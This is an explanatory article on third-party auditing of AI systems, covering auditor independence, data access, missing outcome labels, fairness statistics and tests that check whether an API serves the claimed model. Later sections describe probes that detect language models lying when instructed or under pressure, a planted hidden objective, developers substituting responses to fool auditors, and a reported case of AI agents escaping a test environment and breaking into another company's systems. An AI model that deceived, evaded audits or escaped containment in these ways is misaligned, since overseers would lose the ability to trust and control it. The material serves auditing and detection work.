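# Third-party auditing of AI systems: what auditors can verify when ground-truth data is missing

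## What an outside audit is and what it means for ground truth to be missing

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or of claims about it, against stated criteria. The criteria can come from a law, a technical standard, a contract or the developer's own advertising. Companies and public bodies use AI systems to screen job applicants, approve loans, moderate posts and advise on bail, and most of the people affected cannot test those systems themselves. Outside auditors are meant to test the systems for them, or at least to tell them whether someone competent has done so.

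ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), an international standard for checking how organisations run themselves, define an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it meets the audit criteria. The auditor conducts the audit, the auditee is the organisation being examined, and the audit client is whoever asked for the audit. Audits of AI products usually involve two more parties: the vendor, which sells the finished system, and the buyer, which uses it on people.

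*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes an audit regime for the most capable AI models, distinguishes verification from evaluation. Verification means confirming whether one specific claim is true, while evaluation means measuring or describing what a system does. An audit can involve both.

An auditor needs something to compare the system's outputs with. Ground truth is the record of what was actually the case, which shows whether an output was right or wrong. If a model predicted that a borrower would default, ground truth is whether the borrower did. Auditors often have to work without ground truth.

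### First, second and third parties

Auditors have long classified audits by the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited. In a first-party audit, an organisation checks itself. In a second-party audit, a customer or another party with an interest in the organisation checks it, or sends someone to do so. In a third-party audit, an independent organisation does the checking, and ISO gives certification firms and government regulators as examples.

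Certification firms depend on fees from the organisations they certify. Italy's accreditation body, which supervises such firms, treats this income as a potential threat to impartiality. It lists certifiers with only one client, or one dominant client, among the cases to watch (ACCREDIA, 2019). The ISO scheme still counts a certifier paid this way as a third party.

Writers on AI disagree about whether an auditor hired by the developer counts as a third party. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives as an example of a third-party audit the human rights assessment of Facebook's entry into Myanmar, which Facebook hired a non-profit, Business for Social Responsibility, to conduct. It also concedes that the terms are unsettled, and that an audit by a hired consultant may not qualify as "external" oversight because of who pays. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira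 de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) classes a consultancy working for the developer as a second party and counts only an organisation with no contractual tie to the developer as a third. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) calls a hired outsider an "external" auditor and uses "third-party" only when the auditee did not hire the auditor. The line between first and second parties also varies. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) counts a different team from the same company as a second party, whereas ISO would call that team's work a first-party audit.

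Hartmann and colleagues count journalists and academics who probe a system from outside as third-party auditors, but *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) does not treat their work as an audit unless they have formal access to the system.

A "third-party audit" may come from an auditor the vendor chose and paid, or from one that has never dealt with the vendor. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) state in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that most third-party algorithmic audits today come from a separate organisation that the auditee pays. They prefer to grade this kind of independence rather than simply declare it. Their scale rises from self-review to a second team in the same reporting line, then to an outside firm paid by the auditee, and finally to an auditor whom somebody else appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access.

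Readers often cannot apply any such scale to published audits. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together, found that over half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role.

Law does not settle who counts as a third-party auditor either. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set out the details in *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023). The rule bars anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool from auditing it, as well as anyone who has a job with, or a financial interest in, the vendor or an employer that uses it. It has no provision on who pays for the audit. It is therefore safest to call an auditor third-party when it is outside both the developer and the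 buyer, and to state separately who paid.

### What the auditor gets to see

Outside auditors tend to have worse access than internal ones. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 audit practitioners and found that they struggled to obtain high-quality, uncompromised data.

The usual names for levels of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines them for AI. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the system and see its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's internal workings, such as its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and can retrain it to see what changes. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model: documentation, training data, deployment details and the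 developer's own test results.

Writers dispute how much access to a model an audit needs, but even full access cannot reveal a fact about the world that nobody recorded. For example, an auditor who can read every weight in a hiring model still cannot tell whether a rejected applicant would have been good at the job.

### Four things that may be missing

"Missing ground truth" is a loose phrase, and it covers at least four different gaps.

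The outcome label is the recorded result for one case, such as whether a borrower repaid. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) gives the standard example from the courts. A judge deciding on bail wants to know whether the defendant, if released, would return to court without committing another crime. If the judge denies bail, nobody can observe the answer.

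Sometimes the auditor has every case on file but no agreed right answers. An auditor of a system that flags hate speech, for example, has to decide which posts it wrongly flagged or missed. Raji and colleagues point out that regulators and institutions often interpret hate speech very differently from the people who experience it. The system's error rate can therefore differ considerably depending on whose interpretation the auditor adopts.

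Group data are records of each person's sex, race, age or other protected characteristic (a trait on which the law restricts discrimination). Without them, an auditor may know exactly whom a system rejected but not whether it rejected women more often than men. The New York rule accounts for missing group data by requiring a bias audit to report how many of the people the tool assessed fall within an "unknown category".

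Missing group data and missing outcome labels affect different measurements. An auditor can compare how often a system selects people from each group without knowing their outcomes, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes. The auditor needs both group data and outcome labels to compare how often the system is right about each group.

The remaining gap is the record of how people used the system, including which version ran, what cut-off score they set, and whether staff followed its advice. This record can determine whether a law applies. Under NYC DCWP's rule, a hiring tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. One recruiter may glance at the score and ignore it, while another using the same tool never opens an application that scored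 below 60. An auditor would need a record of what each recruiter did to determine which use the law covers. Where logs exist, they usually come from the system under audit, which Ghanem and Al-Bander regard as a weakness in itself.

### Why the records are missing

The auditor has to find out why a record is missing, because some records can be obtained with a signature or by waiting, and others never can.

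Many outcome labels are missing because of the decision being audited. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls this censoring. For example, when a defendant is detained before trial, no one can observe what they would have done if free. Outcome labels that exist only for people whom an earlier decision let through are called selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) finds them in loans, school and job admissions, health care and criminal justice, which are among the areas where people most want audits. The people let through are seldom typical of everyone who applied. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that testing credit-lending algorithms on approved applicants gave researchers a systematically misleading picture of accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

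*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* distinguishes two kinds of missing ground truth. In some cases, the label exists for everyone but has not been observed. A patient has a tumour or does not, whether or not a doctor orders a scan, and a later scan could find it. In other cases, the label comes into existence only if the decision is favourable. A loan that the bank never made has no repayment history, so an auditor cannot obtain one on any budget.

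Delay is a milder problem. Nobody can yet say whether last spring's borrowers will pay off their thirty-year mortgages, though early missed payments give a hint. Diakopoulos (2026) observes in *Auditing AI Behavior* that it takes a long time to see whether AI meets some of the standards people would like to hold it to, which makes those standards a poor fit for audits. Waiting does not help much with disputed judgements, because ten more years of posts will not make people agree on what counts as hate speech.

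Other records exist, but their holders refuse to share them or are not allowed to. One reason is privacy law. Cen and Alur note that even EU regulators must satisfy tests of necessity and proportionality before they handle personal data. Another is secrecy, which is sometimes justified. Brundage and colleagues, who want much deeper audits than exist today, accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential. They also report that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

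Finally, nobody may ever have collected the data. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, blame incomplete documentation and poor system logging, and say that developers moving quickly between projects tend to see record-keeping as optional. Data can also be missing through no one's fault, because a new product has no history to examine. New York's rule lets auditors use test data when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, if the published summary explains why and describes where the test data came from.

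### Counting errors

Suppose for a moment that nothing is missing. A tool screens 100 applicants, and somebody knows for certain which of them are qualified.

| | Qualified | Not qualified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 30 (true positives) | 10 (false positives) | 40 |
| Rejected | 20 (false negatives) | 40 (true negatives) | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

"Positive" means only that the tool selected the person, and "true" means that the decision was correct. The tool made 70 correct decisions out of 100, so its accuracy is 70%. That figure doesn't distinguish between two kinds of mistake that affect different people. The employer wastes an interview when the tool makes a false positive, while a qualified applicant loses a chance at the job when it makes a false negative.

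Precision is the share of selected people who are qualified, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. Recall is the share of qualified people who are selected, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. A vendor could truthfully advertise 75% precision while its tool rejects 40% of qualified applicants.

Two error rates come from the same table. The false negative rate is the share of qualified people whom the tool rejects (20 out of 50, or 40%), so it is always 100% minus recall. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom the tool selects (10 out of 50, or 20%). People often confuse this with the share of selected people who are unqualified, which divides the same 10 people by the 40 selected and comes to 25%.

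An auditor can calculate precision from the top row of the table alone. Recall also depends on the 20 qualified people in the bottom row, whose outcomes are usually unknown because they were rejected.

Auditors also have to cope with samples. Suppose a tool has selected many thousands of people, and an auditor checks a random 100 of them and finds 75 qualified. The true precision is probably near 75%, but another random 100 would have given a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval puts a range on this. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the usual approximation is

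$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which here gives 66.5% to 83.5%. The "95%" describes the method: if the auditor drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. With 400 people and the same 75%, the range shrinks to between 70.8% and 79.2%. Halving the width takes four times the work.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. The formula assumes that the sample is random and that the auditor knows the right answer for everyone in it. If outcomes are known only for applicants the tool rated highly, adding more of these applicants narrows the interval around a figure that may be wrong for applicants in general.

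### A hiring example

In an invented example, an employer uses a vendor's tool to screen 1,000 job applicants, and the tool either advances or rejects each one. Every applicant belongs to group A or group B, but the employer has a group on file for only 800 of them.

| Group on file | Applicants | Advanced | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| B | 300 | 126 | 174 |
| None | 200 | 90 | 110 |
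| Total | 1,000 | 466 | 534 |

The employer can learn more about the 466 by interviewing them and by seeing how those it hires do on the job, but it cannot learn in either way how the 534 would have done.

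## Turning a vendor's claim into a test and asking for the data

Suppose the vendor in the hiring example advertises its tool as "accurate and free of bias". No record could prove that wrong, because the phrase leaves open which version of the tool it covers, which applicants, what counts as accurate, and how large a difference between groups would count as bias. The auditor has to start by getting the vendor to agree to something narrower, such as:

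> At the cut-off this employer uses, version 4 of the tool advances applicants from group A and group B at rates no more than 5 percentage points apart.

This names a version, a metric (the gap between selection rates) and a threshold (5 points). It is still vague about the population, which matters more than one might expect. Among the 800 applicants with a group on file, the tool advanced 50% of group A and 42% of group B, a gap of 8 points. If the claim covers only those 800 people, it is false and the audit is over. If it covers the people who will apply next year, the 800 are only a sample, and the gap has a margin of error. The usual 95% interval for a difference between two shares is

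$$(p_A - p_B) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}}$$

which here runs from 0.9 to 15.1 points. The 5-point threshold lies inside that range, so the claim may be true or false.

The auditor's finding then depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test in which the auditor starts from a presumption and gives it up only if the evidence is strong enough. If the auditor presumes that the tool complies, the tool passes, because there isn't enough evidence here to show otherwise. The tool fails on the same data if the auditor presumes that it doesn't comply, because passing would then require proof that the gap is 5 points or less.

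The presumption also affects how much data people hand over. A small sample rarely overturns a presumption, so an employer presumed to comply does best by releasing very little. Cen and Alur point out that New York's hiring law doesn't specify which presumption auditors should start from, and that it rewards employers for withholding data if auditors presume compliance. They also see a problem with the law's demand for "statistically significant" audits, since significance applies only to rejecting a presumption. An auditor who presumes compliance and examines a compliant tool shouldn't expect a significant result, however much data the employer sends.

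The parties also need to agree on how often the auditor may wrongly fail a compliant tool. A common allowance is 5%, but it applies to each claim separately. An auditor who tests 20 true, independent claims at that level has a 64% chance of rejecting at least one. It is better to settle the list of claims before the data arrive.

The table below covers the commoner types of claim. The thresholds are only examples.

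| Claim, rewritten | Data that would settle it | What the auditor can still check without ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| "Finds the best people": advances at least 80% of qualified applicants | Outcome labels for a random sample of everyone screened, including people the tool rejected | Whether the same application gets the same score twice, and whether trivial changes of layout move the score |
| "Free of bias": selection rates within 5 points of each other | Group data and the tool's decision for every applicant | The smallest and largest gap that the missing group data allow |
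| "Equally accurate for everyone": recall within 5 points across groups | Group data and outcome labels for the same people | Selection rates, if group data exist |
| "Ignores sex and race": changing only the applicant's sex leaves the score unchanged | The full list of inputs and enough queries to vary one input at a time | Nearly all of it, since paired tests need no outcome labels |
| "Catches hate speech": misses no more than 5% of posts that break a written policy | Labels from reviewers who applied that policy to a random sample of posts | How often reviewers disagree, which limits how firm any error rate can be |
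| "Does not deceive users": fewer than 1 deceptive reply in 1,000 | Replies that somebody has reliably labelled honest or deceptive | Whether the model contradicts itself when the same question comes in different words |
| "A human decides": recruiters open every application the tool rejects | Logs of scores, of what recruiters opened and of final decisions | The settings, screens and written instructions that recruiters work from |

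### When the data are thin or altered

Organisations that agree to supply data often supply only some of it. They may send a sample, delete columns, make the figures less precise to protect privacy, or replace real records with artificial ones. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) measured how each of these changes affects an audit by simulating audits on complete datasets and then degrading the data.

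One study gave simulated auditors three levels of data. An auditor with "tables only" gets counts of correct and incorrect predictions for each group. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used such counts in 2021 to investigate the tax administration's fraud-detection algorithm for childcare allowance. Its figures served as evidence of indirect discrimination in proceedings against the government. An auditor with "rows and outputs" gets a record for each person, with the model's prediction either included or available by querying the model. An auditor with "rows without outputs" gets the records but no predictions and cannot query the model, so the auditor has to train a copy using a description of the original's type and settings.

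One dataset covered about 25,800 people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015, and the model predicted who would reoffend within three years. The other covered 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State, and the model predicted who had public health insurance. Zaccour and colleagues trained each model on 70% of the data, audited it for racial gaps on the other 30%, and repeated this over 100 random splits. They also built versions with much larger gaps by reassigning people between the groups.

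Small samples sometimes reversed a modest gap. With a true gap of 7 points in the parole data, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people showed the wrong group at a disadvantage, as did 25% of samples of 500. An auditor with one of those samples would have reported that the model slightly disadvantaged white people when it actually disadvantaged Black people. These rates probably overstate the risk in an audit of one finished product, because the simulation also retrained the model for each split and resampled the data, which adds variation that an auditor of a fixed model doesn't face. By the formula above, sampling error alone would reverse a 7-point gap in roughly 1% of samples of 1,000 and 5% of samples of 500. Even so, if the employer in the hiring example sent a random 200 of the 800 applicants with a group on file, about one such sample in ten would wrongly show group B ahead.

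Deleted columns affect an audit only if the file lacks the model's recorded outputs and the auditor has to run the model again on incomplete rows. When Zaccour and colleagues removed the least important columns, the estimated gap became unreliable after five to seven deletions in the parole data and after only two or three in the insurance data. Where the true gap was large, the missing columns pulled the estimate towards zero. An auditor who has never seen the model's full list of inputs can't tell that this is happening.

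Missing values also make estimates less reliable if they are more common in one group. When the disadvantaged group lacked 1% of the values in the five most important columns, only 72% of estimates stayed within the range that complete data gave. When auditors had to train a copy of the model, only 25% did. Training a copy also left less data for measuring the gap, because the auditor had to use most of the rows for training. For the parole model, the auditor would have needed about 160% more data to get reliable results this way.

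Privacy noise was fairly harmless in the tests by Zaccour and colleagues. Differential privacy adds random noise to published figures so that nobody can tell whether any one person's record was included. The privacy budget, ε, sets the amount of noise, and a smaller ε means more. In the version tested, the noise shifts each count by 1/ε people on average, so 2 people at ε = 0.5 and 20 people at ε = 0.05. With more than 5,000 people in the data, even ε = 0.05 gave usable results. With 1,000 people, the auditor needed ε of about 0.5 or more, and even then the estimates were often inaccurate in size, though they seldom led to the wrong conclusion. Noise matters more when counts are small. In the hiring example, an error of 20 in the 126 people advanced from group B would move that group's selection rate by almost 7 points, nearly the whole gap.

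Synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble the real records, were much worse. Zaccour and colleagues tried four generators. Data from one, PrivBayes, made treatment look equal whether the real gap was small or large. The other three preserved some of the gap but understated it, and in the high-gap versions hardly any of their estimates fell within the range from the real data. An auditor should refuse synthetic records for this purpose.

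All of these auditors had the true outcome and racial group for every person in the data. Real auditors usually face the same defects and are also missing some of those records.

### How much access to the model

The auditor also has to decide how much access to the model to insist on. Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone can't support a rigorous audit. A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so the auditor has to guess which ones might cause trouble, and misses rare failures. Querying also tests the whole product at once, so the auditor can't examine the model apart from the filters around it. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

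White-box access lets an auditor search more effectively for inputs that make the model fail, by calculating how each small change to an input would shift the output. The auditor can also retrain the model briefly to see whether a capability that the developer tried to remove comes back. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect examples of even-handed answers. It would be stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't tailor its answers if no classifier could predict from the model's internal activity whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal.

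Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for a living, defends black box auditing in the mathbabe blog post *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). O'Neil uses all the available historical data to see how a system treated actual people, rather than guessing at inputs. She thinks auditors should find out whether a system harms anyone and leave the causes to engineers, because a firm paid to do both would have a reason to find faults it could then fix. In her view, flawed internal reasoning doesn't matter as long as the system consistently passes a good battery of discrimination tests, and explanations of algorithms are "almost always nonsense".

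This disagreement is partly about terminology. The historical records that O'Neil relies on come from companies that cooperate voluntarily or because a regulator compels them, and an auditor who can only query the system would never see them. In Casper and colleagues' terms, that is closer to outside-the-box access than to black-box access. But the disagreement is also substantive, because historical records can't show what a system would do with an input that nobody has sent yet. This limitation matters much more for a chatbot that strangers are trying to break than for a hiring tool that sees similar applicants every month.

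Cen and Alur take a position in between, regarding query access as the minimum for any audit because it lets the auditor test the actual product. The same training data or code can produce many different models, so an auditor who sees only the data or code can't tell how the finished model behaves. Whether the auditor needs more than queries depends on the claim. For New York's hiring law, which concerns selection rates, they see no clear need for more than queries and knowledge of the applicant population. A claim about what the developer intended, or whether it followed good practice, needs other evidence.

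Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) took measurements that bear on the dispute in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Cen also co-wrote the Cen and Alur paper). They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do three auditing tasks. They varied the probe's access to the model, the number of queries, and the size of the probe, which stood in for computing power. At the lowest level of access, a probe saw only the model's final answer. Higher levels added the raw score behind that answer, then the model's internal layers, starting with the one nearest the output. They ran each combination 64 times.

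In the fairness task, the probe had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, using between 4 and 100 queries. The models were 1,650 small classifiers trained on artificial data. A larger probe cut the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points, and more queries cut it by 4 to 10 points once the probe was fairly large. Access to the model's internals cut it by only 1 to 3 points, as one would expect, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, and the probe already had the outputs. The result on computing power is less useful, because an auditor who has 100 outputs and knows everyone's group can subtract one average from the other on paper. The probe needed thousands of parameters because it had to learn to do this from examples.

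Another task was to catch a developer who responds to the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random substituted response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the final answers stayed at about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Averaged over query counts and probe sizes, access to the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, the layer nearest the output by 0.06, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The total was about 0.69, so even with full access an average probe misranked about three pairs in ten. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per model.

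The lie-detection experiments used four language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. The probes learned from replies in which the model either told the truth about a simple statement or, when instructed to deceive, gave a wrong answer about one it could otherwise judge correctly. Access to the internal layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer added at most 0.01. More examples could make up for some of the missing access. With 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, the probes reached 0.90, compared with 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, they reached 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Results also varied considerably between models. Using only the text of the reply, probes scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma.

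These scores fell sharply when the probes met kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, the average dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. The new lies included denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose, and giving a different answer under pressure than in neutral conditions. On the latter, probes for two of the models did no better than chance. More training examples tended to lower the scores slightly, as did more access for some kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which would be absent when a model lies for some other reason.

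How much access an auditor needs depends on the task. For fairness gaps, the results support O'Neil's position, as well as Cen and Alur's view that queries can be enough for claims about rates. For substituted responses, they support Casper and colleagues, because queries that returned only final answers revealed nothing. The results on familiar lies also support Casper and colleagues, as does an earlier experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data found a planted objective that a team with only query access missed. But for familiar lies, nearly all the benefit came from one layer, which is far less than the whole model. No one's preferred level of access solved the problem of unfamiliar lies, because the probes needed labelled examples, which an auditor worried about a new kind of deception won't have.

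The fairness and substitution results also come from tiny classifiers, and Goyal and colleagues don't claim that the same trade-offs hold for other audits. They suggest that auditors and developers bargain over access, queries and computing power together. Other terms can matter as much. Goyal and colleagues describe an outside investigation after OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

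### Stopping when the evidence is enough

Queries cost money, and vendors may limit them. An auditor who fixes the number of queries in advance will often use far more than needed. Sequential tests let the auditor check the results repeatedly and stop early, because their stopping rules account for the repeated checks. Recalculating an ordinary confidence interval after each query and stopping at the first clear result is unsafe, because with enough checks chance alone will often produce one.

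Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, built such a test for fairness claims. The auditor examines one case at a time. After each case, the auditor finds the pair of selection rates that best fits the results so far while breaking the tolerance δ, and the pair that best fits them while respecting it. The test statistic compares the two:

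$$\Lambda_t = \log\frac{\max_{|p_A-p_B|>\delta} L_t(p_A,p_B)}{\max_{|p_A-p_B|\le\delta} L_t(p_A,p_B)}$$

Here $L_t$ is the probability of the first *t* results if the true rates were $p_A$ and $p_B$. The auditor declares a violation when $\Lambda_t$ reaches 2.77, where the violating pair fits the results 16 times as well as the compliant pair. The auditor declares compliance when $\Lambda_t$ falls to −1.56, where the compliant pair fits nearly five times as well as the violating pair. Otherwise the auditor keeps testing cases, and reports an inconclusive result after 4,000 cases or when the cases run out.

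Pitsiorlas and colleagues tried this on models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, allowing a gap of up to 5 points between men and women. They used two standard datasets, Adult and ACS, and ran each test 20 times.

| Dataset and metric | True gap (points) | Average cases used | Correct verdicts | Inconclusive | Correct with a fixed sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, selection rate | 17.2 | 191 | 100% | 0% | 100% of runs, 4,000 cases |
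| ACS, selection rate | 9.2 | 2,349 | 75% | 25% | 100% of runs, 4,000 cases |
| ACS, recall | 2.0 | 2,711 | 70% | 30% | 95% of runs, 4,000 cases |
| Adult, recall | 7.5 | 2,751 | 20% | 80% | 100% of runs, 3,362 cases |

The test needs far less data when a model exceeds the limit by a wide margin. Close to the limit, it is usually inconclusive but rarely wrong. The hiring tool's 8-point gap is close to the 5-point limit, so its auditor shouldn't count on stopping early.

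With access to the model's raw scores, the ACS selection-rate test needed an average of 708 cases instead of 2,349. Access did not consistently reduce the number of cases needed for the recall tests. A test on raw scores also doesn't quite test the original claim, since two groups can have different average scores and still pass the cut-off equally often. Pitsiorlas and colleagues borrowed their stopping points from a simpler kind of test, so the 5% target for wrongly failing a compliant model isn't guaranteed. The recall tests also depend on outcome labels for rejected people.

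### Getting the vendor to take part

In the hiring example, the employer has the applications and the vendor has the model, so the auditor needs both to cooperate. Such cooperation appears to be uncommon in published audits. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* reviewed 58 documents on audits of whole systems, where one would most expect vendors to be involved. Only 25.9% discussed direct involvement by outside vendors, who helped supply the audit trail but did not lead the work. Nearly 75% used an internal auditing approach. The review suggests this may be because insiders already have the access the work requires.

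Some of those audits may have involved vendors that weren't mentioned, and about two-thirds of the documents propose an auditing method instead of applying an existing one. But the review also describes audits that ran into the problem. AstraZeneca's dependence on outside partners for training data and models limited what its auditors could examine. Auditors of Pymetrics, a hiring platform, examined only one product because they couldn't access the other tools. Fuller access is possible, as with medical devices, where an international programme of shared inspections gives regulators full access to the systems they audit.

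### A data request for the hiring example

The auditor could send the employer and the vendor a request like this one, together with the agreed wording of each claim.

1. From the vendor: the version of the tool that screened these applicants, the dates of any updates during that time, and a list of every input the tool uses.
2. From the employer: the cut-off score, and the date of any change to it.
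3. From the employer: one row for each of the 1,000 applicants, including the 534 whom the tool rejected, with the score and decision recorded at the time. Replace names with codes. Do not send a sample or synthetic records.
4. From the employer: the information that the tool received about each applicant, with blank entries left blank.
5. From the employer: the group on file for 800 applicants, and how the employer collected it. Mark the other 200 as unknown, and do not guess.
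6. From the employer: interview results, job offers and later performance ratings for the 466 whom the tool advanced, and for anyone whom a recruiter interviewed despite a rejection.
7. From the employer: logs that show which applications recruiters opened and when they overruled the tool.
8. From the vendor: permission to submit up to 4,000 test applications of the auditor's choosing, and to see the raw score for each.
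9. From the vendor: its own test results for accuracy and for differences between groups, with a description of the people in the test data.
10. From both: a written reason for refusing any item.

The auditor needs item 3 most, because it lets them compare selection rates even if the vendor never replies. If privacy rules bar the employer from releasing individual rows, the auditor can ask for counts of applicants advanced and rejected in each group, including the group marked unknown. The employer should then state whether it added noise to those counts and, if so, what value of ε it used.

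## Checking that the evidence comes from the real system

A company that picks the sample or the model version for its own audit can make its system look better than it is. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trust only the answers that auditors collect themselves, because outsiders cannot verify what a company reports about its own system.

The auditor of the hiring tool can't be that strict, because the tool made its 1,000 decisions before the audit began and only the employer and the vendor have the records. But the auditor can check those records against things the employer doesn't control, starting with the checks that take the least work.

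### Samples and totals

The auditor, not the employer, should choose which records to examine. The employer first hands over the complete list of applicant codes, which must be final before anyone knows which codes will be drawn. The auditor then draws 100 at random and asks for the original application, the score and the reply that each person received. If 30 of the 1,000 rows didn't match the originals, a random 100 would include at least one mismatched row about 96% of the time.

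Sampling the list can't reveal applicants who are missing from it, so the auditor compares the total with someone else's records, such as the job board's count of applications or the vendor's invoices, if it charges per application. Suppose the invoices cover 1,060 applications, 60 more than the list. Among listed applicants whose group is recorded, the gap in selection rates is 8 percentage points in favour of group A. Depending on who the 60 missing people were, the true gap could be anything from 15 points in favour of group A to nearly 2 in favour of group B. Many discrepancies have ordinary explanations, such as duplicate applications, but the auditor should see evidence for them.

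### Comparing the audited version with the one customers use

For a tool that gives each application a fixed score, this check is simple. The auditor resubmits some of the recorded applications through an ordinary customer account and compares the new scores with the recorded ones. If they differ, something has changed.

Auditors need a statistical test for language models, because the models normally generate text partly at random. Comparing replies word for word can fail even with the randomness switched off. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues sent 100 queries to commercial services this way, and the replies never exactly matched those from the same models on the researchers' own machines.

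Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a test for this. The auditor sends the same prompts several times to a commercial interface and to a trusted copy of the model. Two replies count as similar if they have the same tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same positions. If both sources run the same model, replies from different sources should be as similar as replies from the same source. The test estimates

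$$D = E[k(p,p')] + E[k(q,q')] - 2E[k(p,q)]$$

where *k* counts matching positions, *p* and *p′* are replies from the trusted copy, and *q* and *q′* are replies from the interface, all to the same prompt. *D* is zero if the two sources behave identically. To see how large *D* could get by chance, the auditor can shuffle the replies between the two piles many times and recalculate it.

Gao and colleagues tried this on 31 commercial interfaces to Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven behaved differently from Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, a provider whose interfaces all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the work before publication.

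Later tests use prompts that reveal more about which model is answering. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask the model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. They ask five such questions 50 times each and compare the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from the official source. An audit cost at most 5 cents on the four models they priced. *KBF* (2026) uses questions near the limits of a model's knowledge. It selects questions that the genuine model answers consistently and, where useful, that a cheaper model answers differently.

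A provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model is harder to catch. Cai and colleagues found that the test from Gao and colleagues did no better than chance when a fifth of the replies came from a compressed version of the model. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) scores each reply by how surprising it would be coming from the claimed model. An honest provider's choice of settings tends to shift all the scores together, so the method corrects for a shared shift and then counts the replies that are still very surprising. The method works only if the auditor has the claimed model's weights.

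In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set up six interfaces and used them to measure the error rates of two tests, the one from Gao and colleagues and LLMmap, which recognises models by their answers to a fixed set of questions.

| Test | What replaced the claimed model | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | A compressed or watermarked version | 77.4% (median) | 5% by design |
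| Same test, tried by Zhang and colleagues | A different model | 81.3% | 4.7% |
| LLMmap, tried by Zhang and colleagues | A different model | 95% | 3% |
| *KBF* | A different model | All 155 | None in 16 |
| Miao and colleagues | A different model | Over 99% correct verdicts for four claimed models | 5% by design |
| *API-TAIL* | A different model, for 10% of requests | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings | 6.9% at most |

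The rates aren't directly comparable, because each team chose its own models and substitutions. With a provider's default settings, *API-TAIL* never detected the substitution when an older release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform, answered 10% of requests.

Neither a fail nor a pass is conclusive. Miao and colleagues found that the right model could fail their test if its settings had changed. The test can't distinguish changed settings from a substituted model, so an auditor should ask the provider about its settings before alleging substitution. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 interfaces from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed LLMmap's check. Gemini-2.5-flash passed at all three resellers, yet it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 84% through Google's own interface. Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish why.

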